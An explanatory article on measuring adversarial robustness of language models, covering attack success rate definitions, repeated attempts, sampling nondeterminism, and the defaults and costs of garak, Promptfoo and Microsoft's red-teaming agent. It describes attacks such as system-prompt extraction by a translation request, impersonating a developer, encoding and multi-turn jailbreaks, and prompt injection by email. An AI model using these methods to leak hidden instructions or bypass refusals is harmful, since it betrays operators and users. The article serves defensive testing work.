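# Adversarial robustness testing of language models: quick and thorough runs, repeated attempts and the limits of small samples

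## What an adversarial test run consists of

Adversarial robustness testing checks how well a language model, or an application that runs on one, keeps to its rules when someone tries to make it break them. The tester sends prompts that aim at a forbidden result, records the answers and counts how often that result appears. It is a form of red-teaming, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes as a methodology for finding flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all include red-teaming in their safety documents, but CSET found few established standards for it, so test designers make many of the decisions themselves, including how to count.

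### One attempt from start to finish

In an invented example, a garden shop puts a chatbot on its website. Before each conversation, the shop's software gives the underlying model a page of hidden instructions: be polite, recommend the shop's own compost, offer up to 15% off if a customer threatens to leave, and never show this page to anyone. The shop doesn't want customers to read the line about the discount. The forbidden outcome is that the chatbot reveals its instructions, and a tester tries to make it do so.

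Asking outright will probably fail, so the tester keeps the same goal but wraps the request in an attack. The new message asks the chatbot to translate into French everything it received before the customer's first line, supposedly as a language check. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the plain request the base prompt and the wrapping a transformation. A transformation can be as crude as adding a phrase to the end ("Begin your answer with 'Sure'") or re-encoding the whole request in another alphabet. It can also leave the request unchanged, which gives the tester a baseline.

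The wrapped message goes to the target, which is everything that helps produce the answer. Here that means the model, the hidden instructions, the limit on answer length and any filter the shop has installed. Changing any of the last three may change the results even though the model is the same. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise explains that a test of an agent, a model that uses software tools over many steps, measures the model and its surrounding software together.

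The last part is the judge, which turns the answer into a verdict of 1 (the attack succeeded) or 0 (it failed). The shop could plant a meaningless code word in the hidden instructions and have a short program search every answer for it. The program costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same verdict on the same answer, but it misses an answer that paraphrases the discount rule without including the code word. A second language model that checks each answer against a written criterion might catch the paraphrase, but it costs more and its verdict on the same answer can vary. Language models served as judges in over half of the testing tools that CSET surveyed, and the tools' documentation did not discuss how reliable those judges were. Both kinds of judge make mistakes, which carry over into the statistics because only the verdicts are counted.

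### Tests, suites and the attack success rate

The French-translation trick, aimed at the hidden instructions, is one test. An attempt consists of sending the test once, collecting the answer and judging it. Some attacks take a conversation of ten or twenty messages, and the whole conversation still counts as one attempt. The tester may run the same test several times, and the number of attempts per test is called the number of repeats, n. All the tests in a run form the suite, and a suite of K tests with n repeats takes K × n attempts. Terms vary between writers. Anthropic, for example, calls a test a task, an attempt a trial and a judge a grader.

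Most reports lead with the attack success rate, or ASR. In its standard form, the tester makes one attempt per test, adds up the successes and divides by K, the number of tests. If 12 of 60 tests end in a leak, the ASR is 20%. This calculation ignores effort. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) notes that a success counts the same whether the attack used one query to the target or its entire allowance.

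Researchers also use different denominators for the attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova and colleagues find the name misleading because most published rates give the share of attack goals achieved, and a study may have made many attacks on each goal. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), by contrast, the ASR is the number of successful attacks divided by all attacks attempted. An ASR therefore means little unless the reader knows what the tester counted and how many attempts each item got.

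### Why the same prompt can get different answers

A language model writes one token, meaning a word or a piece of one, at a time. At each step, according to a University of New Mexico guide, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software then draws one. The temperature setting controls how lopsided the draw is. The software divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature, then converts the results into probabilities. In an example from Neo4j, a database company, three candidate words have chances of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% at temperature 1. At 0.5, the most likely word rises to 86.7% and the least likely drops to 1.6%. At 2, the most likely word falls to 50.6% and the least likely rises to 18.6%. The order of the words never changes, and the draw is random at all three settings.

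A refusal from the garden shop's chatbot is therefore one of several answers it could have given. Suppose that, after the French-translation message, the chatbot has a 97% chance of choosing an opening that leads to a refusal and a 3% chance of choosing one that leads to a translation. Most attempts will fail, and about one in thirty will leak the page. The per-attempt success probability, p, is the share of attempts that would succeed if the tester could repeat the test forever. Testers can't observe p directly because they see only verdicts, and NYU's *Effect of Temperature* warns users that they may need repeated runs to get a representative sample of what a model writes.

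Setting the temperature to zero does not make the results fully deterministic, according to Real Python, a programming tutorial site, and many current models do not allow it. Real Python reports that Anthropic's interface rejects any value except 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6, and NVIDIA's *openai reasoning* documentation lists temperature among the settings that most of OpenAI's reasoning models do not accept. Where the setting is available, a test at zero describes the shop's chatbot only if the shop runs it at zero.

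### Three rates from the same verdicts

Suppose the tester tries five wordings on the chatbot, four times each. "Leak" marks a successful attack and "held" a failed one.

| Test | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask outright | held | held | held | held | 0 of 4 |
| Ask for a French translation | leak | leak | leak | leak | 4 of 4 |
| Pose as the shop's web developer | held | leak | leak | held | 2 of 4 |
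| Promise a good review | held | held | held | held | 0 of 4 |
| Ask for the instructions as a poem | held | leak | held | held | 1 of 4 |

Seven of the twenty attempts succeeded, so the mean over attempts is 35%. Three of the five tests produced at least one leak, which gives 60%. Only one test, the translation trick, succeeded on every attempt, which gives 20%. All three figures are correct. A tester who ran each test only once would have reported 20% with the results in the first column, or 60% with those in the second.

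The mean estimates how likely a leak is when a customer sends one of these messages once. More repeats make the estimate steadier without tending to raise or lower it.

The share of tests with at least one success measures how often a persistent attacker, who resends the same message after a refusal, gets through. It is written ASR@N, where N is the number of attempts allowed. It can only rise as N grows, so the figure is useless without N. For the hidden instructions, this rate matters most, because the shop loses its secret once a single customer copies the page and posts it, however many earlier attempts failed.

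The share on which every attempt succeeds identifies reliable exploits, and it cannot rise as the repeats increase. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, use this idea in a measure called Consistency for Attack Success, which multiplies the 0-or-1 verdicts together so that a single failure makes the result zero. They argue that a prompt that works on every query is strictly more dangerous than one that worked once by chance. That is right for an attacker who gets one chance per victim, say by hiding a message in an email that a company's AI assistant will read. The difference matters much less for the garden shop, where the attacker can simply send the prompt again.

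Testing software offers all three. Inspect, the evaluation tool of the UK's AI Security Institute, averages repeated runs by default, and UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* lists the alternatives as pass_at_k (at least one of k attempts succeeds) and pass_k_k (all k succeed). These names come from tests of ability, so a tester who uses them for adversarial tests has to check whether the tool counts the chatbot's successes or the attacker's. If it awards a point when the chatbot resists the attack, pass_at_k gives the share of tests on which the chatbot resisted at least once. That is 80% in the table, which sounds reassuring but doesn't measure how often a persistent attacker succeeds. For that, the tester needs to subtract pass_k_k, which is 40% here, from 100%, giving 60%.

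### The chance of at least one success

A short formula connects the mean with the persistent attacker. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 - p. If the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 - p)^N. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

1 - (1 - p)^N

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates this for p = 1%. A single attempt succeeds one time in a hundred, but the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%. It is less than 90% because some runs of 90 contain two or three successes and others contain none. The chance rises because the attacker tries more times, not because the attack improves. The chance that all N attempts succeed is p^N, which shrinks quickly as N grows, even for strong attacks. With p at 75%, three attempts in a row all succeed about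 42% of the time.

The formula assumes that p stays fixed and that no attempt influences another. An attacker who reads each refusal and rewrites the message accordingly breaks both assumptions. The formula also does not work with the average p of a whole suite. If two tests each succeed 20% of the time, both will almost certainly have succeeded at least once after 49 attempts, so ASR@49 is close to 100%. If one test succeeds 40% of the time and the other never does, the mean is still 20%, but ASR@49 cannot exceed 50%.

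Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023, and drew 49 answers per request at each of many sampling settings. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. Many requests became somewhat less likely to succeed on a single attempt, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, which is enough over 49 attempts.

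Comparing a single-attempt rate with an at-least-one rate can therefore make one attack look better when it isn't. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2, in which Generation Exploitation scored 89% and Greedy Coordinate Gradient scored 31%. Generation Exploitation drew 392 answers per request and selected the most promising one. Greedy Coordinate Gradient refined its prompt over 500 steps and then drew a single answer. With 392 independent attempts, a request whose p is 1% yields at least one success 98% of the time. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but comparing these two percentages can't establish that.

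Repeating a harmful request can get a model to comply even without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in their original wording. With one answer per request, their strictest judge counted no successes, so a test that stopped there would have reported a clean result. When they sampled 100 answers to each request at temperature 0.8, the same judge found at least one success on half of the requests. The exact share is uncertain, because their own informal reading put it at about 42%, while a cruder judge that only looked for refusal phrases put it at 100%. The model is also small and old.

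### Breadth, repeats and cost

More repeats would settle many of these doubts, but each attempt takes at least one live call to the target, usually followed by a call to a judge, and some attacks need many calls per attempt. One attack that Nguyen and colleagues ran starts from five versions of a request and rephrases each up to five times, which can produce 25 answers from the target for a single goal. Over 50 goals, that is up to 1,250 answers, compared with 50 for a one-message attack. The rewriting and checking take further calls.

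If the garden shop can afford 1,000 one-message attempts, it could run 1,000 different tests once each. Any one test with a p of 1% would then have a 1% chance of revealing a weakness. With 100 tests and ten repeats, that chance rises to about 10%, and with ten tests and a hundred repeats, to about 63%. But by then the shop has dropped 990 of its tests, and one of those might have worked every time. CSET presents the choice between depth and breadth to people picking a testing tool, but anyone with a limited budget faces it too. A tester can't have many tests, many repeats and a small bill all at once. In practice, many people never make the choice themselves and just use the tool's default settings.

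## Quick and thorough settings in testing tools, and what they cost

Default runs of different testing tools can differ in size by a factor of 2,000 or more. A default run of garak, NVIDIA's open-source scanner for language models, can send 80,000 or more requests to the target. A default scan with Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent sends 40, according to Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent locally (preview)*. Both tools report attack success rates.

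### Choosing probes and prompts

garak organises its prompts into probes, and each probe goes after one weakness. One begs the target for a Windows 10 product key, for instance, and another hides instructions inside a CV. The judges go by the name of detectors. In garak's core configuration, three settings do most to determine the size of a run. The tool uses every probe that is active by default, aims for at most 256 prompts per probe, and sends each prompt five times, which it calls five generations. A probe that fills its allowance therefore makes 1,280 requests. The limit of 256 is a soft cap because some probes ignore it, and garak's documentation warns that lowering it makes the results less accurate. If every prompt goes out five times, 80,000 requests correspond to about 16,000 different prompts.

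The configuration also contains a switch named `lite`, on by default, which NVIDIA's documentation describes in two incompatible ways. NVIDIA's *Configuration Schema*, written for a service called NeMo Auditor that runs garak, says `lite` restricts runs to fast probe variants. It recommends the setting for iterative development and tells users to turn it off to include slower, more thorough probes. According to garak's own configuration page, `lite` only controls whether garak displays a caution that the run might not be very thorough.

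garak's account looks like the right one. NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* prints the default configuration that comes with the service, and there `lite` is off. Yet the list of default probes still has the lightweight versions, such as a short test of whether the target can complete memorised Guardian articles, and leaves out the full version of the same test. Someone who turns `lite` off and expects a thorough run may have changed only a message. It is safer to name the full probes explicitly. For a quick run, garak supplies a ready-made configuration called `fast`, which goes through a selection of light probes and skips the additional detectors.

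NVIDIA's default configuration for the service makes about 79,070 requests, with three repeats per prompt rather than five. NVIDIA sorts garak's probes into tiers by importance, and even this configuration leaves out some from the top tier, including one that disguises a harmful instruction and gets the model to reconstruct and answer it.

### How strategies multiply the count

Promptfoo, another open-source tool, builds its suite from plugins and strategies. A plugin generates adversarial prompts for one kind of failure, and a strategy rewrites or wraps them. The prompt-extraction plugin, which tries to get a chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions, is the obvious choice for the garden shop. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* gives the default as five tests per plugin. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 plugins, so running five tests from each would make 785 tests before any strategy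 was applied.

Languages multiply the count again, because Promptfoo generates tests for each one. Contexts, which describe situations such as a logged-in customer or an administrator, also multiply it. One example configuration on the page asks for ten tests per plugin, with two plugins (hate speech and mentions of competitors) and three languages (English, Spanish and French). If the ten applies to each language, that makes 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 plain tests. The example also applies a strategy called `jailbreak`, which adds 60 attacked versions. The suite then has 120 tests if the tester keeps the plain ones, which a separate strategy named `basic` controls.

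The number of calls is higher still. The `jailbreak` strategy is an adaptive attack in which a second model rewrites the prompt after each refusal and tries again. Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* explains that such attacks stop when they succeed or use up their token budget. If each attacked test takes ten rounds on average (an invented figure), the 60 attacked tests need 600 calls to the target and the plain ones another 60. Attacks on a well-defended chatbot rarely stop early, so it costs more to test than a weak one, and a budget based on a trial run with a weak model will probably be too small for a strong one.

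The count is easier to predict with Microsoft's agent. By default it generates 10 attack prompts for each of four risk categories: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. With no strategies selected it sends those 40 prompts as they are, which Microsoft itself calls the most naive approach. Each strategy then sends a converted copy of the whole set, so the total is

prompts per category × categories × (1 + strategies)

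Microsoft's example uses one prompt in each of four categories and sends each prompt unchanged and with four strategies, for a total of 1 × 4 × 5 = 20 prompts. Selecting all three preset difficulty groups adds five strategies: Base64 encoding, reversed text, Morse code, a rewrite into the past tense, and a combination of past tense and Base64. That raises the default scan from 40 prompts to 240. Microsoft's curated set has at most 100 prompts for each of these four categories, so a scan with the same five strategies could reach 2,400 prompts.

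This arithmetic assumes one message per attack, but Microsoft's page is inconsistent about whether attacks are limited to one. According to a note, the agent supports only single-turn text conversations, yet the list of strategies includes Multiturn and Crescendo, the second of which works up to the harmful request gradually. The version that runs on Microsoft's servers has a setting for the number of turns, and the example in *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud* sets it to five.

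Default settings also need checking, because they can differ between related tools. Microsoft built the agent on its open-source framework PyRIT, which has a matching scenario. When the user specifies no strategies, PyRIT selects the easy group of attacks and adds the plain prompts as a baseline, whereas the agent, according to its documentation, uses only the plain prompts.

### Repeats and how tools report them

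Of these three tools, garak gives repeats the most attention. Its guide to faster runs suggests reducing the number of generations from five to save time, but warns that a single generation can miss "transient LLM behaviours" and recommends at least two. If an attack succeeds on 20% of attempts, one attempt finds it 20% of the time, two find it 36% of the time and five find it 67% of the time, so the recommended minimum would still miss this attack more often than not.

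Promptfoo's red-team configuration has a setting for the number of tests per plugin but none for the number of repeats. Microsoft's default is 40 prompts, each tried once. With either tool, a tester who wants repeats has to arrange them, for example by running the same suite again. Adding more tests to a plugin isn't equivalent, because the tool writes new prompts instead of resending the old ones.

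When a tool repeats its prompts, the tester needs to know how it combines the verdicts. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report* describes a commercial scanner that runs each prompt several times and counts one success if any attempt succeeds, which gives the at-least-one rate, ASR@N. garak's standard figure averages all the attempts, but its reporting documentation now describes a second measure, hit@k, on the grounds that the average understates the risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

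garak also reports confidence intervals, and they are on by default. It uses a method called the bootstrap, which draws new samples at random from the run's own verdicts, 10,000 times over, and records how much the success rate moves. The range that covers the middle 95% becomes the interval. garak adjusts for the detector's mistakes if it has measurements of them and otherwise treats every verdict as correct. It calculates an interval only from 30 verdicts upwards, so saving on repeats can remove it altogether. A probe with ten prompts produces 50 verdicts at five repeats but only 20 at two. The command-line options in garak's May 2026 pre-release let the tester change the confidence level, raise or lower the minimum of 30, or turn the intervals off.

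### Working out the price

For a suite in which every test has the same structure, the cost is approximately

tests × variants × repeats × turns × (target call + attacker call + judge call)

"Tests" are the plain prompts, "variants" is the number of versions of each prompt (including the plain one if the tester keeps it), and "turns" is the number of messages the attacker sends in one attempt. The bracket contains the price of one call of each kind. An attack that uses a fixed template needs no attacker call, and judging by keyword search costs almost nothing.

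Suppose the garden shop's provider charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and that each request contains 500 tokens, including the hidden instructions, and each answer 300. The input costs $0.002 and the output $0.006, so one target call costs $0.008. Readers can replace the four assumed numbers with figures from their own provider and logs.

| Run | Target calls | Cost of target calls |
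|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's agent, default | 40 | $0.32 |
| Microsoft's agent, three preset attack groups | 240 | $1.92 |
| garak, default size cut to one repeat | 16,000 | $128 |
| garak, default size cut to two repeats | 32,000 | $256 |
| garak, default | 80,000 | $640 |

The garak rows are based on an assumed full run of 80,000 requests, with five repeats for every prompt. The actual number of requests depends on the version and which probes are active.

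Longer answers can raise the cost of a run considerably. Some models write long reasoning before they answer, and providers commonly charge for it as output. If each call produced 3,000 output tokens instead of 300, it would cost $0.062, and the 80,000-call run would cost $4,960.

Attacker and judge calls can together cost more than the target calls. If both roles use a model at the same prices as the target, an attacker call that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 300 costs $0.010, and a judge call that reads 1,000 and writes 50 costs $0.005. Promptfoo's example would then cost $5.28 for 660 target calls, $6.00 for 600 attacker calls and $3.30 for 660 judge calls. The target accounts for little more than a third of the $14.58 total, which covers only two plugins and excludes the calls that write the original 60 prompts. At the same rate, all 157 plugins would cost about $1,140.

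The formula underestimates the cost of long conversations. A model needs the earlier messages as context, so the software normally sends the whole conversation again at every turn. If each turn adds 400 tokens to the history, 300 from the last answer and 100 from the attacker's next message, the target processes 23,000 input tokens over ten turns rather than the 5,000 used in the formula. Calling the target for one conversation then costs about $0.15 instead of $0.08, unless the provider discounts repeated input.

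### What each saving gives up

Cutting whole attack types saves the most money but leaves the largest gap in coverage. NVIDIA's demonstration configuration runs two probes with seven repeats each, so it tests those two attacks more often than the default does but tests no others. NVIDIA's tiers at least give the tester a reason for choosing one probe over another. Choosing a different tool also changes the coverage. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, compared garak, PyRIT and two other scanners and found differences in both coverage and reliability. The tools have changed since then, but a large run of one scanner still can't test attacks that only another contains.

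A less drastic way to save computation is to reuse old attacks. garak has one probe that runs AutoDAN, a method for generating attacks, and another, AutoDANCached, that sends prompts AutoDAN produced earlier. The cached probe skips the computationally intensive search, but its prompts aren't tailored to the chatbot under test, so if they fail, that is weaker evidence of what an attacker could achieve with a fresh search.

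Using fewer prompts per attack type keeps every type in the suite but tests fewer wordings of each. If one in a hundred prompts in a large pool for one attack type works every time, a random selection of 256 would contain at least one working prompt 92% of the time. A selection of 64 would contain one 47% of the time, and Promptfoo's default of five only about 5% of the time. Real suites aren't random selections, and a good attack writer will do better than this, but a plugin that finds nothing in five tests still hasn't ruled out much.

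Cutting repeats is, in theory, the simplest way to shorten a run, because the number of model calls falls in exact proportion and every prompt is still tested. But the shorter run can miss attacks that work only sometimes. How far to cut depends on how successes are spread across the tests, so no single number of repeats suits every suite.

Leaving out multi-turn attacks removes the most expensive items and, if Promptfoo's figures are right, some of the most effective. The company rates simple encodings such as Base64 as cheap and estimates that they increase attack success by 20–30%, while it rates Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, as expensive and estimates an increase of 70–90%. These are a vendor's estimates for its own product, and the garden shop's chatbot may behave quite differently. Cost is also a poor guide to effectiveness in the same table. A simulated mischievous user has the top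 cost rating and an increase of only 10–20%, while a combination of known single-turn jailbreaks has a medium rating and an increase of 60–80%. A tester who can't afford multi-turn attacks could start with that combination.

A cheaper judge doesn't change the attacks, but it could misjudge the result of any of them. garak normally runs only the primary detector for each probe, which its documentation describes as fast, and it describes adding the extended detectors as thorough. On the prices above, a language-model judge adds $400 to an 80,000-call run. A tester who wants to save that money by using a keyword search should first look for measurements of the keyword search's accuracy. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes a report that gives each detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, and its recall, the share of real successes that it catches.

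Unlike the other savings, this is one the tester can sometimes reverse. Microsoft's agent can save every attack and answer to a file, so the shop could use a cheap judge today and pay for a better one next week without calling the chatbot again. This works for fixed prompts, but in an adaptive attack the judge's verdicts help decide what the attacker sends next and when it stops, so a poor judge also makes the conversation itself a worse test.

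### Why parallel calls save time and not money

Runs that send requests one after another often take days and sometimes weeks, according to garak's documentation. If each call took three seconds, 80,000 calls in a row would take about 67 hours. With 32 calls at a time, the number garak's maintainers suggest for a target on a remote server, the same run would take a little over two hours. The bill would still be $640, because the provider charges by the token and the run uses the same number either way.

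Sending requests in parallel usually saves less time than expected. garak finishes one probe before it starts the next, so a slow probe delays all the later ones. Teams with enough computing capacity can avoid this by starting a separate run for each probe and merging the reports afterwards. Multi-turn attacks have a stricter limit, because different conversations can run in parallel but the attacker has to wait for each answer before writing the next message in a conversation. The provider may also drop requests if too many arrive at once, and garak then has to send them again.

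When the tester rents hardware to run the model, the bill depends on the hours used, so finishing sooner saves money. But this is also harder with local models, because garak generally runs them one request at a time.

### From each change to each release

Microsoft recommends running tests when a team upgrades or fine-tunes the model, before the application goes live, and on a schedule afterwards. It suggests local scans for the prototype and cloud runs with larger combinations of strategies and risk categories before deployment. NVIDIA similarly advises using fewer repeats for fast iteration and more for statistical confidence.

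Promptfoo can run inside continuous integration, the automatic checks that software teams run whenever someone changes the code. A tester can tag each run with its identifier and the exact version of the code. If a chatbot starts to fail after several people have edited its instructions, the tags show which version of the code each run tested.

The same staging can happen within one run. Red Hat's *Chapter 5. Test model safety with automated risk assessment* describes an assessment that begins with adversarial prompts across several categories of harm and then applies increasingly aggressive techniques. Microsoft also advises trying the plain prompts first. This order can save money, because a chatbot that complies with a plain harmful request needs fixing before anyone pays for ten-turn conversations.

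For the garden shop, running a 40-prompt scan after each of 50 edits a month would cost $16 a month in target calls, and an 80,000-request run before a major release would cost $640. The size of a code change is a bad guide to which run it needs. Switching to a new model may take only one edited line, but it can change the answer to every prompt in the suite, so it calls for the thorough run.

Scores from the quick and thorough runs are not comparable, even for an unchanged chatbot. Suppose Microsoft's agent gets 8 successes from its 40 plain prompts, a rate of 20%. If the thorough run adds five strategies that all fail, the rate over all 240 attacks drops to 3.3%. In garak, adding probes can instead make the chatbot look weaker. By default, its report gives each group of probes the score of its worst member, so adding probes can lower a group's score but never raise it. To see whether the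 chatbot has improved, the shop should compare runs of the same type.

Thorough runs can also supply tests for quick ones. Promptfoo's `retry` strategy puts previously failed tests back into the suite to check whether an old weakness has returned. In a quick run, repeats matter most for these tests. If an attack works 20% of the time and the developer's fix does nothing, a single retry will miss the weakness 80% of the time, while ten retries, which cost eight cents per old failure, will all miss it only about 11% of the time.

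## Why the same attack succeeds on one run and fails on the next

An attack that works 20% of the time can succeed on one run and fail on the next even if the chatbot hasn't changed. Most of this variation comes from the random sampling of words in the model's replies. The server's arithmetic can also differ slightly between requests, an attack that generates its own messages rarely writes the same ones twice, and the company hosting the model may have changed something since the last run.

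### One early word can decide the outcome

The first words drawn in a reply matter most because every later word depends on them. If the garden shop's chatbot starts its answer to the French-translation message with "Sorry", a refusal will nearly always follow. If it starts with "Voici" (French for "here is"), the hidden instructions will probably follow.

Suppose a suite has 100 tests, each with a p of 5%, and the tester runs it twice with one attempt per test. Each run finds about five successes. But any one test has only a 0.25% chance of succeeding in both runs, and there is a 78% chance that no test does. A developer who tried to fix the first five weaknesses between the runs might conclude that the fixes had worked and that five new weaknesses had appeared, even if the fixes had changed nothing.

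### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same answer

At temperature 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring word, so there is no random draw, but answers can still differ between runs. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) traces most of the difference to the number of requests a server processes together.

The difference between runs starts with rounding. Computers store the numbers inside a model with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it gets 1,234 and rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

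A model's word scores come from very long sums whose rounding depends on the order of addition, and that order depends on how busy the server is. To use the hardware efficiently, the server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch. When the batch is large, each processor core can add up the numbers for one request from start to finish. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software may split one sum between several cores and then combine the partial totals. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding.

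The same message can therefore get slightly different word scores at different times of day. Usually one word leads by a wide margin and the difference has no effect. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a near-tie in a recipe, where the next word is "eggs" with a probability of 0.500 or "butter" with 0.499. A tiny change in the scores is enough to reverse the order, and the rest of the text may then differ too, because the model continues from the new word.

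Results can vary between runs because the load on the server changes unpredictably, and a user can't see or control it. Parallel processing alone doesn't explain the variation, though it is a common explanation, on the theory that cores finish in an unpredictable order. In one test, multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result each time. *DiFR* (2025) describes another source of variation in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their internal networks. Other requests in the batch can affect which networks a token goes through.

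Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The model produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers switched to routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

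These routines slow the server down. In a separate trial with a smaller model, a batch of 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later cut the overhead to about 34%. A tester who runs an open-weight model can choose to accept the slowdown, but someone who tests a hosted model generally has to use the provider's routines.

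A judge might give all eighty biographies the same verdict. Rounding changes a verdict only if it tips a near-tie between an option that leads to refusal and one that leads to compliance. Repeats at temperature 0 may also be less independent than they look. If a tester sends them all within one minute, the server may be about equally busy throughout, and the answers may match each other more closely than they match next week's.

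### Attacks that write their own prompts

The attacker model in an adaptive attack also samples its words at random. Suppose it impersonates the garden shop's web developer. One time in ten it writes a convincing message, which causes a leak 60% of the time, and its other messages never work. The overall chance that an attempt succeeds, p, is then 10% × 60% = 6%.

If the tester saves a convincing message and resends it, it will work about 60% of the time, while a weak one will fail even after a hundred repeats. Resending a message measures the chatbot's weakness to that one wording, so the tester has to run the whole attack again to measure how well the attack method works against this chatbot. A report on an adaptive attack needs to state which kind of repeat it used, because the same chatbot can score 6% when the whole attack is rerun and 0% or 60% when a saved message is resent.

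Fixing the attacker's random seed, the number that determines its sequence of random draws, may not make an attack repeatable. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls the sampling but not the numerical differences that come from the server. In a conversation, the attacker's next message also depends on the target's last answer. If the chatbot replies "I can't share that" in one run and "I'm afraid that's private" in another, the attacker works from different text, and ten turns later the two conversations may have little in common. A tester who wants to examine a success later should save the whole conversation, since rerunning the attack may not reproduce it.

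### Changes to a hosted model or its filters

A provider can also change the target between runs. Joshi and colleagues warn that cloud companies may replace a model with a new version under the same name without telling anyone. OpenAI's `system_fingerprint` code identifies the configuration behind an answer. OpenAI says it may update the numerical part of that configuration a few times a year, and comparing the codes from two runs can reveal such an update.

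Filters can change while the model stays the same. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which also covers the older GPT-5.6 models, describes classifiers that check GPT-5.6's output for misuse in cybersecurity and biology as the model writes it. OpenAI says it is continuously updating these safeguards. An attack that worked on Monday may therefore fail on Thursday because of a new filter rather than the shop's own edits.

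A small change to the sampling settings can eliminate a rare failure. Many systems use a limit called top-p: the software keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to the limit, and discards the rest before choosing one at random. According to Anthropic's *Release Notes*, the company lowered its default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models in May 2025. Suppose an answer has a 99.5% chance of beginning with a refusal word and a 0.5% chance of beginning with a word that leads to a leak. The software kept both words under the old limit, but the refusal word reaches the new limit by itself, so the leak can no longer start that way. A tester who didn't read the notes would have seen the same model name before and after the change.

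The tester can separate the shop's changes from the provider's by keeping the old version of the chatbot and testing it alongside the new one. If the old version leaked in 6 of 60 tests on Monday and the new version leaks in none on Thursday, the fix may have worked or the provider may have changed something. If the tester runs both versions on Thursday and interleaves their attempts, both run against the same model and filters.

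### How often verdicts flip

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much refusals vary in four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Larsen took 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and sent each one to every model 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). This produced 70,080 answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged whether each answer was a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

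A request "flips" if its answers don't all get the same label. On average, 7.8% of requests flipped across the five answers at temperature 0, and 19.4% flipped at temperature 1.0.

| Model | Flipped at temperature 0 | Flipped at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

The results at temperature 0 fit the idea that wording changes far more often than verdicts. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 17.6% of the requests, but the verdict flipped on only 9.2%. At least 9 of those 81 flips came from the judge, which gave different labels to identical text.

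The flip rate also counts changes from refusal to partial compliance, so it can overstate the share of requests on which an attack sometimes works. Across all 20 answers, 24.9% of requests flipped on average, but the figure falls to 11.4% if only full compliance counts as a success.

The flip rate also depends on the number of attempts. If each answer to a request has a 5% chance of getting a different label from the usual one, the request will flip in about 23% of sets of five answers and 64% of sets of 20. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of repeats therefore aren't directly comparable, and a request that didn't flip in five attempts may still do so later.

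Larsen used plain requests with no attack added, and instability was concentrated in particular topics. Of the 112 requests that keyword matching classed as copyright-related, 89.3% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of their 20 labels agreed, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were unstable. A suite without copyright requests might therefore show fewer flips. Successful attacks could cause more flips, because they move a model from firm refusal towards the point where it might either refuse or comply. Larsen leaves open how adversarial prompts and larger models would behave.

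### What three attempts can answer

Larsen also calculated how often a single attempt agrees with a larger sample, but only for Llama 3.1 8B and with a different judge, Llama 3.1 70B. A single attempt matched the most common label among all 20 answers 92.5% of the time. It matched the most common label among the five answers at the same temperature 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. These figures somewhat overstate agreement, because the attempt is itself one of the answers that determine the most common label.

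Taking three samples per prompt raised agreement to 95.1% across all temperatures and 94.8% at temperature 1.0. In the conclusion, Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt for 95% reliability. The advice in the abstract is more detailed: one sample at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when a study mixes temperatures.
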